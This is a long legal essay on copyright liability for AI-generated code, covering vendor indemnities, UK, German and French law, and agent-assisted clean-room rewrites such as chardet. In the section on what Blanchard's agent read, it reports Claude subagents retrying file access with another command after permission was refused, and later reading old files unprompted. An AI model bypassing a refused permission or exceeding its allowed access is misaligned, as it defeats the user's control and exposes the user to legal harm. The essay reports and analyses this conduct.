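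Ayres and Balkin would make an AI company's fair use defence depend on the precautions it takes. A vendor that filtered prompts and output, updated its filters and responded to copyright owners' requests would have a safe harbour, and courts would not have to compare every output with every original. They cite Copilot's optional filter as an example. But courts currently assess fair use for a particular use of a particular work, and a vendor could meet the proposed conditions with a filter that misses the 48 lines once the agent renames a variable. The proposal also would not protect the customer who ships those lines.

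The legal scholar Michael Goodyear would go further and treat the AI system as a fictitious person that infringes copyright. In *Who Is Responsible for AI Copyright Infringement?*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, he imagines a student who asks Claude for a love song and posts a recording of it without realising that the lyrics resemble a Taylor Swift hit. Goodyear argues that neither the student nor the vendor caused the copying in the sense the volition test requires, because the system determined the wording. Treating the system as the direct infringer would let courts hold people liable only for their own fault. For instance, a vendor that learned of a specific problem would have to act to prevent similar copying.

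Goodyear's 2024 proposal relied on a rule that *Cox* has since removed, which made people liable if they knew of an infringement and materially contributed to it. His proposal would treat the system as the direct infringer, but the system has no money. Without the rule, the copyright owner could hold the vendor liable for contributory infringement only by proving that it induced infringement or provided a service tailored to it. Goodyear also rejects treating the vendor or user as the system's employer, because that would make them liable for every infringement. His proposal would not necessarily protect the test-case company, because holding the system responsible for writing the lines doesn't settle who distributed them.

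Shruti Rajagopalan argues that personhood for AI is neither necessary nor sufficient. In the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), she observes that corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have all acted in law through human officeholders whom a court can find, question and replace. If an AI system had legal status but no such officeholder, the library's owner would have nobody to collect from.

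### Vendor indemnities

The *Rearden* court quoted an earlier court's explanation that the innocent infringer must bear the loss because he, unlike the owner, can make inquiries, buy insurance or obtain an indemnity. Disney had such an indemnity from DD3. In 2023, AI vendors began offering business customers indemnities, promising to defend them against copyright claims over output and to pay the resulting judgments or settlements. The table compares the vendors' standard terms in 2025. Vendors revise these terms often and large customers negotiate their own, so a company has to read its own contract.

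| Vendor | Who had cover | Filters | Changed or combined output | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and GitHub | Commercial customers of listed products | Customer had to leave them on; for Copilot, the public-code filter had to be set to block | Excluded if the customer knew or should have known that the change or use was likely to infringe | Same test |
| OpenAI | API and enterprise customers | No cover if the customer disabled, ignored or failed to use relevant filters or citations | Excluded | Excluded if the customer knew or should have known the output was likely to infringe |
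| Anthropic | Customers on commercial terms | No particular filter named | Excluded where the claim arose from the change or combination | Excluded if the customer knew or reasonably should have known that its use infringed |
| Google | Customers of listed cloud services | No cover if the customer disabled, bypassed or disregarded filters or citations | Covered only unmodified output | Excluded if the customer knew or should have known, or kept using the output after an owner's notice |

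People on free or personal plans generally had no promise that the vendor would pay for their legal defence, so a volunteer who submits agent-written code to an open-source project may have to pay for his own.

The exclusions for changed and combined output are poorly suited to code, because developers routinely edit what an agent writes and a function is useful only in combination with the rest of a program. Anthropic's wording is more favourable to the test-case company, because the owner's claim arises from the 48 lines and would exist without the surrounding product. OpenAI's exclusion, read literally, could cover almost any function that a customer puts into its own software. Google's could apply if the developer renamed only one variable.

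A company whose Copilot product cannot block matches should ask GitHub how the filter condition applies. For code generated through its Azure cloud service, Microsoft accepted a filter that only labelled matches, provided the customer complied with the licences the filter cited.

The developer's ignorance helps the company more in a claim against the vendor than in a defence against the library's owner. If he had no warning, left the filters on and did not edit the function, the company has a good case for making the vendor pay. If he ignored a match report, the company will probably have to pay for the infringement itself. The words "should have known" put careless developers at risk too, and a vendor could point to the licence file in the agent's log. Even if the vendor pays, the company must still remove the protected lines or get their owner's permission to use them.

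## Not knowing under British, German and French law

If the test-case company sells its product in Europe, the library's owner can sue over the copies in each country under that country's law. Britain, Germany and France, like the United States, all treat an unknowing copier as an infringer, but their laws differ on when that copier owes damages.

### Copying and dealing in Britain

Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, anyone who copies or adapts a work without permission, or puts copies of it on the market, commits primary infringement, whatever they knew. The law firm Pinsent Masons distinguishes this from secondary infringement, which covers people who handle infringing copies. Sections 22 and 23 apply to someone who imports such a copy, possesses it in the course of business, sells it or distributes it. According to Adde (2026), in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, that person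 is liable only if they knew, or had reason to believe, that the copy infringed.

If a manufacturer ships televisions with the 48 lines in their software and a British shop resells them, the manufacturer is a primary infringer and the shop is at most a secondary one. Ignorance is therefore a complete defence for the shop until it has reason to believe that the televisions infringe. In *LA Gear v. Hi-Tec Sports* (1992), a High Court judge held that a defendant has reason to believe this if he knows facts that would lead a reasonable person to conclude that the goods infringe. Facts that would only raise a suspicion are not enough, and the defendant gets some time to assess what he knows. The shop could therefore take a few days to look into a letter from the library's owner, but it couldn't ignore the letter for months.

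The test-case company is a primary infringer like the manufacturer, because it made and distributed its own copies. It is not in the shop's position, even though its agent supplied the function ready-made.

### When a British court can't award damages

Section 97(1) of the 1988 Act rules out damages against an infringer who did not know, and had no reason to believe, "that copyright subsisted in the work". The owner can still seek an injunction (an order to stop) or the infringer's profits.

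This defence is for people who reasonably believed that a work was not in copyright. Someone who reprints a novel, reasonably thinking that its author died a century ago, may qualify, but not someone who knows that a text is recent and is mistaken about who owns it. A developer who relied on a false MIT notice would not qualify either, because the notice names a copyright holder. British copyright normally lasts until 70 years after the author's death, so hardly any program is old enough to be out of copyright.

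The test-case developer has a better argument than most. He did not know that the library existed, so he could not have known that it was under copyright, and he thought the agent had written the function. But section 9(3) of the Act gives copyright even to computer-generated works with no human author, and the owner is the person who made the arrangements for creating them. A developer who believed that a machine wrote the code therefore had no good reason to think it was free of copyright. He would have thought that his company owned the copyright. A court that read section 97(1) literally might still accept his argument, since the section refers to copyright in the library. That would be generous, because it would excuse many people who were mistaken only about whose work they had copied.

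### *Getty Images v. Stability AI*

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in London, alleging that Stability had trained its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on Getty's pictures. Before the trial ended, Getty dropped its claims about the training and about some of the images the model produced. Pinsent Masons suggests that Getty had trouble proving that the acts took place in Britain. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith of the High Court formally dismissed both claims in a follow-up ruling, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025). Her order recorded that Getty had abandoned them, so that nobody could later suggest that the court had decided them.

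That left secondary infringement. An imported article counts as an infringing copy if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright, and Getty argued that the model was such an article. The European Audiovisual Observatory recounts that in November 2025 Smith accepted that software could be an "article". But she held that the model was not an infringing copy, even though Stability had copied pictures to train it, because it did not store any of Getty's pictures. She described the weights as "purely the product of the patterns and features" learned in training (quoted in Barry Sookman, 2025).

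The Getty ruling is of limited use to the vendor of a coding model. Clifford Chance's *AI and copyright* points out that the court had no evidence that the model in that case had memorised any specific work. Researchers have already made commercial models reproduce programmers' fixes, so the owner of a software library might be able to supply such evidence.

Smith gave Getty permission to appeal on a question about which "the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ". The appeal concerns the meaning of "infringing copy" and will not reopen whether Stable Diffusion stores the works it trained on (Popple and Acton, 2026). The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

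If Getty wins, ignorance could matter to British companies that run a downloaded coding model on their own servers. They would possess the model in the course of business, so section 23 could make them liable if they knew or had reason to believe it was an infringing copy. A company could plead ignorance at first, but the plea would weaken once a court had ruled against that model or a copyright owner had sent a detailed complaint. Companies that use a vendor's model over the internet possess no copy of the weights, so they would not face this risk.

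### Section 97 of the German Copyright Act

Section 97 of the German Copyright Act treats injunctions and damages separately. Under its first subsection, an owner can get an injunction without proving fault if the infringer is likely to repeat the infringement, which German courts normally presume. Replacing the 48 lines would not usually rebut the presumption. The company would also have to sign an undertaking to pay a penalty for any further violation.

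Under the second subsection, an infringer owes damages if he acted intentionally or negligently. The owner can base the claim on his own loss, the infringer's profits or a reasonable licence fee. German courts set a high standard of care and generally expect anyone who uses a protected work to check that he has the right to do so. An infringer who took all reasonable care can still owe a licence fee under the law of unjust enrichment, because he got for free something that others pay for. If the library's owner sells commercial licences for €4,000, a blameless company might owe him about that much.

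Under Section 100, a blameless infringer can avoid an injunction by paying compensation if stopping would cause him disproportionate harm and the owner can reasonably be expected to accept money. The test-case company would struggle to show such harm, since it can write a different server-scoring scheme in an afternoon.

### Fantec and the supplier's assurance

The closest German precedent for relying on an agent's word is a 2013 case about a media player. Fantec, a German distributor, sold the player with software that included iptables, a GPLv2 program that filters network traffic. Harald Welte, one of the iptables developers, had caught Fantec breaking the GPL in 2010, and Fantec had signed an undertaking with a penalty for breach. In 2012, volunteers at a workshop compared the player's software with the source code Fantec offered for it and found the source code incomplete.

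Fantec replied that its Chinese supplier had assured it that the source code was complete. The Hamburg Regional Court held that Fantec was negligent to rely on that assurance, and that a distributor has to check for itself or get an expert to do so, even if that costs money. The court ordered Fantec to pay a penalty of €5,100 and to disclose details of its distribution of the player.

Coding agents offer similar assurances. Taylor Wessing (2026) warns that they add comments such as "this is MIT" to their output, and that developers rely on the comments instead of checking the licence file. An agent's comment deserves less trust than the promise from Fantec's supplier, because the supplier could have asked its engineers where the code came from, and Fantec could have sued it for breaking that promise.

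Licence labels that people attach to their own work are also unreliable. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,077 AI models labelled with one of three permissive licences and found that 95.8% lacked the licence text. By contrast, 74.2% of applications on GitHub included both the text and a copyright notice. A missing text does not prove that a label is wrong, but a court that followed *Fantec* would have good reason to expect a company to check more than the label.

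*Fantec* differs from the test case because Fantec knew that its player contained GPL software and had reason to be careful after an earlier violation. The test-case developer had no sign that any GPL code was present, and looking for an unknown library is harder than checking the source code of a known one. The decision also comes from a regional court and doesn't bind other German courts. Still, a snippet scanner would probably have found 48 verbatim lines at little cost, so a German court could easily find it negligent to ship agent-written code without a scan. The company would have a good defence to damages if the agent had restructured a memorised function so thoroughly that no scanner could match it.

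### *GEMA v. OpenAI*

A week after the *Getty* judgment, the Munich Regional Court reached a different conclusion about what a model contains. GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, had sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine songs. ChatGPT reproduced large parts of the lyrics word for word in answer to simple requests, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025).

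The Munich court held that training had copied the lyrics into the model itself, because they could be recovered almost verbatim. It did not matter that the weights store text differently from an ordinary file. The court compared the model to lossy compression, which makes a music file smaller by discarding some detail. European Union law has an exception for text and data mining, which lets companies copy works to analyse them, but Mondaq reports that the court did not extend it to lasting copies inside a model.

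GEMA could show the German court near-verbatim lyrics, while Getty had no example of a memorised photograph. An English judge might therefore rule differently on a model that reproduces a library's code line by line.

OpenAI argued that its users were responsible for the output because their prompts had produced it. The court held OpenAI responsible because it had designed and trained the model. A developer who asks an agent for a download function makes a similarly simple request, so the court's reasoning would help the library's owner sue the vendor. It would not necessarily help the developer, because GEMA sued only OpenAI and the developer's company makes further copies. Clifford Chance criticises the judgment for not clearly separating liability for training the model, using it and generating output.

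The court granted an injunction and upheld the claim for damages, with the amount to be decided later. Because German law requires fault for damages, the court must have considered OpenAI at least negligent. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to MME (2026), and the appeal was still pending at the end of July, when *KI-Urteil* (2026) reported on GEMA's next case.

In that case, the Munich court held that the music generator Suno had infringed copyright in six songs, partly by storing them in its model. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) describes the ruling as a direct contradiction of *Getty*. The ruling adds little independent support for the view that memorisation is copying, because GEMA brought both cases before the same chamber. It is not final either.

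The EU's highest court may settle who is responsible for AI output. In a case between the publisher Like Company and Google, a Hungarian court has asked it whether a chatbot's provider is liable when the chatbot reproduces press articles in response to a user's prompt (Stephenson Harwood's *CJEU to rule on AI and copyright in a landmark case* sets out the questions). An adviser to the EU court has suggested that Google could be liable, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. The judges don't have to follow that opinion. Their interpretation of EU law would bind German and French courts but not British ones.

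If the Munich court's view of memorisation is upheld, a German company could infringe copyright just by downloading a coding model that has memorised the library. The copyright owner could seek an injunction even if the company did not know what the weights contained, but would need to prove negligence to get damages.

### *Entr'ouvert v. Orange*

French civil law makes fewer allowances for an innocent copier. The Court of Cassation, the highest court for civil cases, held in 2008 that infringement does not depend on fault or bad faith. In a 2006 dispute over a song, it held that when a work resembles an earlier one, the defendant has to show that the resemblance came from coincidence or a common source. A developer who doesn't know where his agent got a function would struggle to show either, so in France his ignorance could help the copyright owner prove copying.

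The best-known French decision on the GPL took more than a decade to reach. Entr'ouvert, a small software company, wrote Lasso, a library that lets people use one login for several services. It offers Lasso under GPLv2 or, for a fee, a commercial licence. Orange, the telecoms company, won a contract in 2005 to provide the login system for a French government website and built Lasso into the software it supplied. Entr'ouvert sued in 2011.

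In 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal held that Entr'ouvert could not sue Orange for infringement, because breaking the GPL was a breach of contract. The Court of Cassation overturned that ruling in 2022 because a contract claim would not give Entr'ouvert all the protection that EU law guarantees software copyright owners. The case returned to the Paris court, which found in February 2024 that Lasso was original enough for copyright and that Orange had infringed by distributing it without meeting the GPL's conditions. The award included €500,000 for economic loss and €150,000 for moral (non-financial) harm.

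Orange had chosen Lasso itself, so the case did not test whether ignorance is a defence. But French judges consider the owner's economic loss, the moral harm and the infringer's profits when they set damages, and the statute has no exemption for someone who infringed unknowingly. The owner of the library in the test case could expect far less than Entr'ouvert received, because his 18 protected lines are a small part of one product.

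### Liability, damages and injunctions compared

| | Does ignorance defeat liability? | Does it defeat damages? | Does it defeat an injunction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Not for those who copy the work or first put copies on the market, but it can for those who only deal in copies | Only if the infringer had no reason to believe copyright existed | No, if he is liable |
| Germany | No | Yes, if he was not negligent either, but he may still owe a licence fee | Rarely, when he can pay compensation instead |
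| France | No | No | No |

A defence to damages doesn't always save the infringer money. Suppose the library's commercial licence costs €4,000 and €5,000 of the company's profits come from the copied lines. In Germany, a company that was not negligent would owe about €4,000. In Britain, a company that succeeded under section 97(1) would owe no damages, but the owner could claim the €5,000 in profits.

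None of the three countries requires the owner to register his copyright before suing, and the losing side usually pays at least part of the winner's legal costs. An author who registered too late to get statutory damages or legal fees in the United States may therefore do better by suing in Europe over the copies sold there.

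## Rewriting licensed code with an agent to escape its licence

A developer who knows which library he wants but dislikes its licence can have an agent write a new program that does the same job. Copyright law allows this if the new code copies none of the library's protected expression. The library's owner may doubt that and sue, and the software industry has traditionally used clean rooms to prepare for such lawsuits.

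### The clean room as evidence

Clean-room development divides the work of rewriting a program between two teams. Heather Meeker sets out the usual steps in *AI Could Be Your Next Team for Clean Room Development*. The specification team reads the original program and writes a document recording which outputs should follow from which inputs. The implementation team, which has never seen the original code, writes a new program from that document alone. If the new program has a bug, the specification team may confirm what the document means but may not suggest a fix, because a suggestion could carry over the original's solution.

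The method became famous through clones of the IBM PC's BIOS, the built-in program that starts the computer and lets other software use its hardware. IBM had printed the BIOS source code in a technical manual, so rivals could read it but not legally copy it. Willison (2026) recounts in *Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation* that in 1982 Compaq had one team study the BIOS and another write a compatible version. Phoenix Technologies followed with its own version in 1984, and *Could AI Reverse Engineer Open Source Into the Public Domain* credits that version with the rapid growth of the PC market.

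*NEC v. Intel* (1989) shows how a clean room works as evidence. NEC sold processors compatible with Intel's, and Intel accused it of copying its microcode, the low-level instructions inside a processor. NEC could not deny having had access to the microcode, because its engineer had studied it. For the lawsuit, NEC had someone who had never seen Intel's version write microcode for the same task, and the result also resembled Intel's. According to *Cheap Reverse Engineering and What It Will Do* (Mandel, Choksi and colleagues, 2026), the court relied on this rewrite to conclude that the similarities came from functional constraints, not copying. The rewrite served as an experimental control, since a feature that also appears in the work of someone who never saw the original is poor evidence of copying.

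NEC won even though the engineer who wrote the microcode it sold had read Intel's, so the law does not require a clean room. In *Sony v. Connectix* (2000), the Ninth Circuit went further and held that Connectix's engineers made fair use of the PlayStation's BIOS when they repeatedly copied it while writing a program to run PlayStation games on ordinary computers. The finished program contained none of Sony's code. Antirez, the programmer who created the Redis database, calls the clean room "just an optimization in case of litigation".

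Reading the original is even less of a problem with open-source code. The GPL and LGPL let anyone read and privately copy the code, so an agent doesn't breach the licence by opening a file. The owner has a claim only if the developer later distributes a program that contains some of the file's protected expression.

### A writer that trained on the original

A human programmer can swear that he never read the library, but a developer can't swear that a commercial model wasn't trained on it. Mandel and colleagues point out that if it was, the model could contaminate the clean room. They suspect that every AI clean room "may be at least a little dirty", since vendors seldom disclose their training data.

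Meeker, a technology licensing lawyer, is less worried about this because she argues that a model trained on enough code should not reproduce any one program. She suggests using AI for either clean-room team, but finds it more attractive for the implementation team when the original is proprietary, because models have mostly not trained on proprietary code. The AI clean room is least reliable for copyleft code, which people most want to free from its licence, because that code is public by design and so more likely to be in the training data.

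Telling the model not to copy is a weak safeguard. When Colombo and colleagues asked ChatGPT for functions from copyleft projects, explicitly asking it not to copy had no reliable effect, according to Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues (2026) in *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting*.

A rewrite can infringe even if the model has never seen the source code. In October 2026 Brandon Thomas released open-source versions of seven Adobe applications, which he had built with Claude Opus 5.5. PhotoCraft, his replacement for Photoshop, relies on published specifications and on comparing its output with hundreds of real Photoshop files. After about two weeks it matched Photoshop on 146 of 170 test files. Guadamuz (2026) cautions in *Recreating Adobe* that it is unclear how much of the code Claude generated and how much Thomas directed. Mandel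 and colleagues see a risk in the interface, because PhotoCraft deliberately reproduces Photoshop's menus, shortcuts and panel layout, and parts of a program's interface can be protected expression. Withholding the source code does not reduce this risk, because anyone who uses Photoshop can see its interface.

### How chardet changed its licence

The best-documented rewrite is of chardet, a Python library that guesses which character encoding a text uses. Mark Pilgrim ported it from Mozilla's code and released it under the LGPL in 2006. He left the public internet in 2011, and Dan Blanchard has maintained chardet since 2012, mostly in his spare time. People now download it more than 130 million times a month.

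In 2015 Python's developers considered adding chardet to the standard library, the code that comes with every copy of Python, but its licence, the LGPL, prevented this. Blanchard complained in 2021 that he had no way to change the licence. Chardet's speed gave him another reason to start again. Version 6.0.0 identified 88% of his test files correctly, up from 65%, but it processed 11 files a second, down from 55, because each new language added another set of checks.

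In February 2026 Blanchard wrote a list of requirements on his phone. The new version had to keep the name chardet and work with existing programs, and it could not be "based on any GPL or LGPL code". Claude wrote the code in five days, and Blanchard released it in early March as version 7.0.0, under the MIT licence. It was more accurate than the previous version and 41 times as fast.

Pilgrim reappeared within days to object. He wrote that the maintainers had no right to change the licence because they had had "ample exposure to the originally licensed code", and that using a code generator did not give them that right. Blanchard agreed that he had not used a true clean room, but called that method "a means to an end, not the end itself". He said he had started in an empty repository "with no access to the old source tree", and that measurements showed the new code was independent.

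### What Blanchard's agent read

Blanchard later published the transcripts of the whole rewrite, which show that the agent did read old code. On the first day, one of Claude's subagents (helpers that the main agent starts for part of a task) tried to list the files in his copy of the old chardet. He refused permission, and it tried another command. The attempts stopped after he moved the new project to a different folder. The agent still read old files on several later occasions:

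| Date | Old files | Who wanted them | What the agent used |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 25 | A list of encodings | Blanchard | Which encodings belong to which era |
| February 25 | A training script and a table of languages | Blanchard | Character substitutions, and which encodings each language uses |
| February 26 | The file that defines the main functions, in two versions | Claude, for a speed comparison that Blanchard had requested | Names and types of parameters |
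| February 27 | The 567-line file that runs the detector, and the main functions again | Claude's subagents, unprompted | A threshold of 0.20, a table of encoding names and some default behaviour |

The last of these is the most serious, because the detector file contains design ideas from Mozilla's code and the whole file was in Claude's context while it wrote. The damage is limited, though, because Claude had finished the new detection engine two days before the February 27 session, which concerned only compatibility with old settings. Git, which records changes to the code, also attributes 510 of the 567 lines to Blanchard and only 32 to Pilgrim.

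Blanchard argues that he can license his own lines however he likes. This is true of what he added, but Git credits a line to the last person who changed it. If Blanchard renamed a variable in a line Pilgrim wrote, Git would credit the line to Blanchard, although most of the expression would still be Pilgrim's.

Claude could also describe much of the old design without being given any source code. It explained how chardet classified bytes, followed them through a table of states and compared character frequencies to break ties. But it left out several components, got a formula wrong and named states that have no names in the real code. Blanchard concludes that the model's memory was not a reliable copy. However, he had asked for a description, and a model that describes a program imperfectly might still reproduce some of its functions word for word.

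His first account to Pilgrim was therefore too favourable. He had blocked the agent from reading the copy on his own computer, but it read old files anyway, some of them at his request. He may not have known about the February 27 reading when he replied, though he could have learned of it from the transcripts on his computer.

### What the similarity scores measure

Blanchard's main evidence came from JPlag, a program that universities use to detect plagiarism in students' code. JPlag turns each program into tokens that represent its syntax, ignoring names, comments and layout, and looks for runs of tokens that both share. Between versions 6.0.0 and 7.0.0 it found an average similarity of 0.04% and a maximum of 1.30%. Most earlier releases had scored above 80% against their predecessors.

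The average similarity is almost useless here because it compares the matches with the combined size of both programs. Version 6.0.0 has about 293,000 lines, nearly all of them generated tables, while version 7.0.0 has about 4,000. Even if every token of 7.0.0 had come from 6.0.0, the average would have been only about 3%. In Blanchard's own results, versions 5.2.0 and 6.0.0 had an average similarity of 3.30%, although the detection code had carried over unchanged.

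The maximum is more informative because it measures the matches as a share of the smaller program. The 1.30% consists of three matches totalling 47 tokens: some import statements, the set-up of a command-line tool, and a list of language codes that JPlag matched with unrelated code. None of this looks like protected expression.

A second tool, Copydetect, found that the old and new detector files were about 10% similar. Most of the overlap was routine, but both files had a table of equivalent encoding names. Blanchard says any programmer would arrive at the same table from the Unicode standard. However, the table seems to have come from the old file, since his log shows Claude's subagents taking a table of encoding names from it on February 27. Copyright probably gives such a table little protection, because it records facts and keeps old programs working, but it was not created independently.

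Blanchard's comparison of the two designs is stronger evidence than any of the scores. The old chardet ran dozens of detectors side by side, each stepping through the bytes and keeping its own running score. Version 7.0.0 passes the text through 12 stages, each of which either identifies the encoding or narrows the list of candidates. Blanchard also found that encoding detectors from Firefox, Google and IBM use the same basic techniques as 7.0.0. These detectors serve as controls, as NEC's clean-room microcode did, although IBM's drew on the same Mozilla research as chardet.

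### Pilgrim's objection and the lawyers' answers

Pilgrim is right that Blanchard and Claude had both been exposed to the old code. In a lawsuit this would prove access and make a defence of independent creation very difficult. To prove infringement, Pilgrim would also have to point to protected expression in version 7.0.0 that came from the lines he owns, and he has not publicly done so.

Richard Fontana, a lawyer at Red Hat who helped to write version 3 of the GPL and LGPL, made this point in March. He saw no basis for concluding that 7.0.0 had to be under the LGPL, because nobody had identified any "persistence of copyrightable expressive material" from earlier versions (Willison quotes his statement). His challenge is fair because both versions are public and anyone can compare them.

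In a Fedora Linux mailing list thread started by Beasley (2026), Fontana also questioned putting the MIT licence on code that was almost entirely AI-generated and might have no copyright. Blanchard then switched to 0BSD, which, unlike MIT, does not require a notice. The change does not affect Pilgrim's claim, because no licence can grant rights that Blanchard does not have.

In *The Chardet Controversy*, Meeker thinks Fontana's copyright analysis is "probably" right and calls the rewrite one of the more conscientious she has seen. She suggests that an AI can act as a neutral party between the people who write the specification and those who write the code. Claude was not neutral in that sense, because it could describe the old design from memory.

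She also calls the reuse of chardet's name and programming interface a key issue, because it could cause confusion with earlier versions. ShiftMag's *License Laundering and the Death of Clean Room* argues that chardet's value lies in people's trust in its name, and that independent code should have its own identity. Corbet (2026), in *The relicensing of chardet*, agrees that a new module called "detectchar" would have been far less controversial. Blanchard replies that a new name would have left most users on the slow version. Trademark law governs names, and Meeker thinks Blanchard may effectively control this one after 12 years as maintainer. Keeping the name doesn't make the code a derivative work, but it did make it harder to present the program as new.

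Pilgrim does not seem to have sued. Beasley said that Fedora could stay on version 6.0.0 for quite a while.

### Sixty-nine rewrites with the original on disk

Corbet noted in March that a rewrite could derive from the original despite a low similarity score, as a translation into the programming language Lisp would. In November, Moumoula and colleagues published an experiment that tested this within a single language.

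Researchers gave coding agents full access to six copyleft Python projects and asked them to rewrite the projects in Python. An operator pasted in fixed prompts, none of which mentioned licences, and never edited the code. Five or six tests compared each rewrite's output with the original's, and the agent then fixed its code to pass them.

In the first part of the experiment, five agents rewrote a face-swapping program under three different prompts. All 15 rewrites passed the tests after repairs, and the first draft took a median of 18 minutes. When the prompt asked for a line-by-line rewrite with new names, the median JPlag similarity was 64%. It fell to 51% when the prompt also asked for a different style of programming, and to 22% when it asked for a completely new design.

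The second part used only the new-design prompt. Three agents rewrote each of the six projects three times, which gave 54 rewrites. Of these, 42 scored below 25% and six scored below 5%. Every agent had the original in its working folder, so a low score doesn't show that the writer had no access to it.

The scores also varied widely between identical runs. Claude's three rewrites of Algo, a tool for setting up private networks, scored 48.2%, 2.2% and 38.7%. Differences between repeated runs accounted for 61% of the variation, and the choice of agent for only 0.1%. In all 18 combinations of project and agent, at least one of the three runs scored below 25%. A developer could run an agent three times and publish only the lowest score, and readers would not know about the other two.

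Moumoula and colleagues then looked for better signs of origin, such as a program's outside libraries and distinctive pieces of text. Rewrites used 54% of the original's outside libraries, far more than unrelated projects did. But new programs that one of the researchers wrote for the same tasks, without copying, also used 54%, because programs that do the same job, such as face-swapping, need much the same libraries. This part of the experiment is weaker than the rest, because the researcher wrote only one program per project and had read the originals.

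Chardet's maximum of 1.30% is lower than the score of any of the 54 rewrites, the lowest of which averaged 1.8%, but it does not prove independence. Rewrites of two different projects, which had no common source, had a median similarity of 3.0% and reached 10.5%. Moumoula and colleagues place chardet's score in that range, which fits both an independent program and a rewrite made with the original at hand. They also warn that most of their projects rely heavily on other people's libraries, so results may differ for a program like chardet, whose value lies in its own algorithms.

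The experiment weakens Blanchard's claim that 7.0.0 is "an independent work" more than his claim that it doesn't infringe. A rewrite by someone who knew the original is lawful if no protected expression survives, and a low JPlag score is some evidence of that. But someone still has to read the two programs side by side, because JPlag ignores names and comments, which are among the most clearly protected parts of a program. In the test case, they were much of the reason 18 lines remained after filtration.

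Bruce Perens, who wrote the Open Source Definition, advised against rejecting AI-rewritten programs for legal reasons if they have "verified low-similarity to other works". After this experiment, that test looks too easy to pass. Moumoula and colleagues recommend asking how many times the developer ran the agent, and give more weight to session records than to similarity scores. Blanchard's transcripts are therefore better evidence than his JPlag table, even though they contain the facts that embarrass him.

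### Rewrites from a specification

The agents in that experiment could see the original throughout. *Launder-Bench* (Hu, Pu and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to a clean room on 282 real projects. An agent read each project and wrote specifications and tests for its parts. The researchers then hid the source code, and the agent rebuilt the project from the specifications alone until it passed the tests.

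Researchers tried 13 detection methods on the rewrites. The best method that worked on every project rated a related pair of projects above an unrelated pair 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Given 20 candidates, it ranked the true source first for 22% of rewrites. The rewrite was also more similar to the source than independent projects of the same kind were in only 1% of cases.

A program written from a specification may be lawful, although Hu and colleagues call such rewriting "laundering". Their results matter more for enforcement, because if an agent's specification passes on the original's distinctive structure as well as its function, the rewrite could infringe, and the owner would be unlikely to find it with these tools.

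### Malus, a clean room for sale

Malus offered to rewrite any open-source project with an agent to escape its licence. Dylan Ayrey, the founder of Truffle Security, and Mike Nolan, a software architect at the United Nations, introduced the idea at FOSDEM, an open-source conference. Their website promised "liberation from open source license obligations" and "legally distinct code with corporate-friendly licensing". Futurism's *Clean Room as a Service* compares the process to the two-team method used for the BIOS copies.

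The site is satire, but 404 Media's *This AI Tool Rips Off Open Source Software Without Violating Copyright* reported that it does what it advertises and belongs to a real company that takes payment. Meeker, in *Malus*, took it for a fake, reasoning that no real company would be foolish enough to describe its product as "legally distinct".

Malus is harder to defend than Blanchard's rewrite, although on paper it separates reading from writing better. Blanchard spent years improving chardet, had technical reasons for the rewrite and published his records. A Malus customer wants only to escape the licence and may know nothing about how the new code was produced. That motive doesn't matter if the output contains none of the original's protected expression, because copyright does not forbid people to avoid a licence they don't need. If some of that expression did survive, the customer would infringe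 regardless of what they knew. The copyright owner could also argue that someone who paid for "liberation" from a licence and never checked the result was reckless.

### The rewrites of Claude Code

After Claude Code's source leaked, developers gave the code to AI tools and published the first rewrites within 48 hours, without using a clean room. The best known, claw-code, began as a Python version. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), Anthropic's takedown notices removed direct copies of the leak but not the rewrites.

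*Vibe Coding* notes that no court has decided whether output counts as independent creation when the original was the AI's input. It is hard to see how such output could, since an agent that converts a file in its context to another programming language is translating it. Anthropic also had not licensed the leaked code to anyone, so the developers could not rely on an open-source licence even for the copies they gave their tools.

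The rewriters' best defence is that copyright may not cover much of the source, because Claude wrote it. They have a much weaker case than Blanchard on copying, but may have a stronger one that nobody owned the code they copied.

### Arranging not to know

Clean rooms and wilful blindness both deliberately keep a developer from knowing something. The law treats them differently because a clean room prevents copying by keeping the developer from seeing the original code, whereas wilful blindness only keeps the developer from confirming that code was copied.

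Switching off the filter that reports matches with public code doesn't change what a developer's agent writes. Any 48 copied lines in the function are there whether or not he sees a warning, and the owner loses only the chance that he would notice them. In a clean room, ignorance does affect the code, because a programmer who has never seen the library's odd names and comments can reproduce them only by coincidence. The company as a whole still knows exactly which program it is replacing, and it keeps records to prove who read what.

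An empty folder and strict permissions can keep the original code out of an agent's context, from which word-for-word copying is most likely, but they can't remove it from the model's weights. Blanchard says he used Claude partly so that the new code would not come from his own memory of the old version. He admits that this did not make the result legally clean, because Claude had also been exposed to the old version.

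Once the developer in the test case learns that 18 of his lines contain protected expression, he might ask an agent to describe how the library scores its servers, check that the description contains none of the library author's wording, and have a new session write the function from it. He would then need to compare the result with the original, which the model may have memorised. This is a proper fix because anyone is free to use the scoring method. If he instead told the agent to change the 18 lines until no scanner detected them, much of the author's arrangement could remain, and his prompt would be good evidence of wilful infringement.

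### Lawful competition or the end of copyleft

Defenders of AI rewriting point out that open source began with rewriting existing software. The GNU project, which produced the GPL, rewrote the Unix operating system, and many of its contributors had seen the code they were replacing. Copyright has never protected what a program does, and competitors' freedom to write their own versions of existing software gave buyers a choice of PCs. Willison, who leans towards thinking the chardet rewrite is legitimate, mentions a commenter who found it absurd that Blanchard's years of volunteer work should bar him from writing a new encoding detector.

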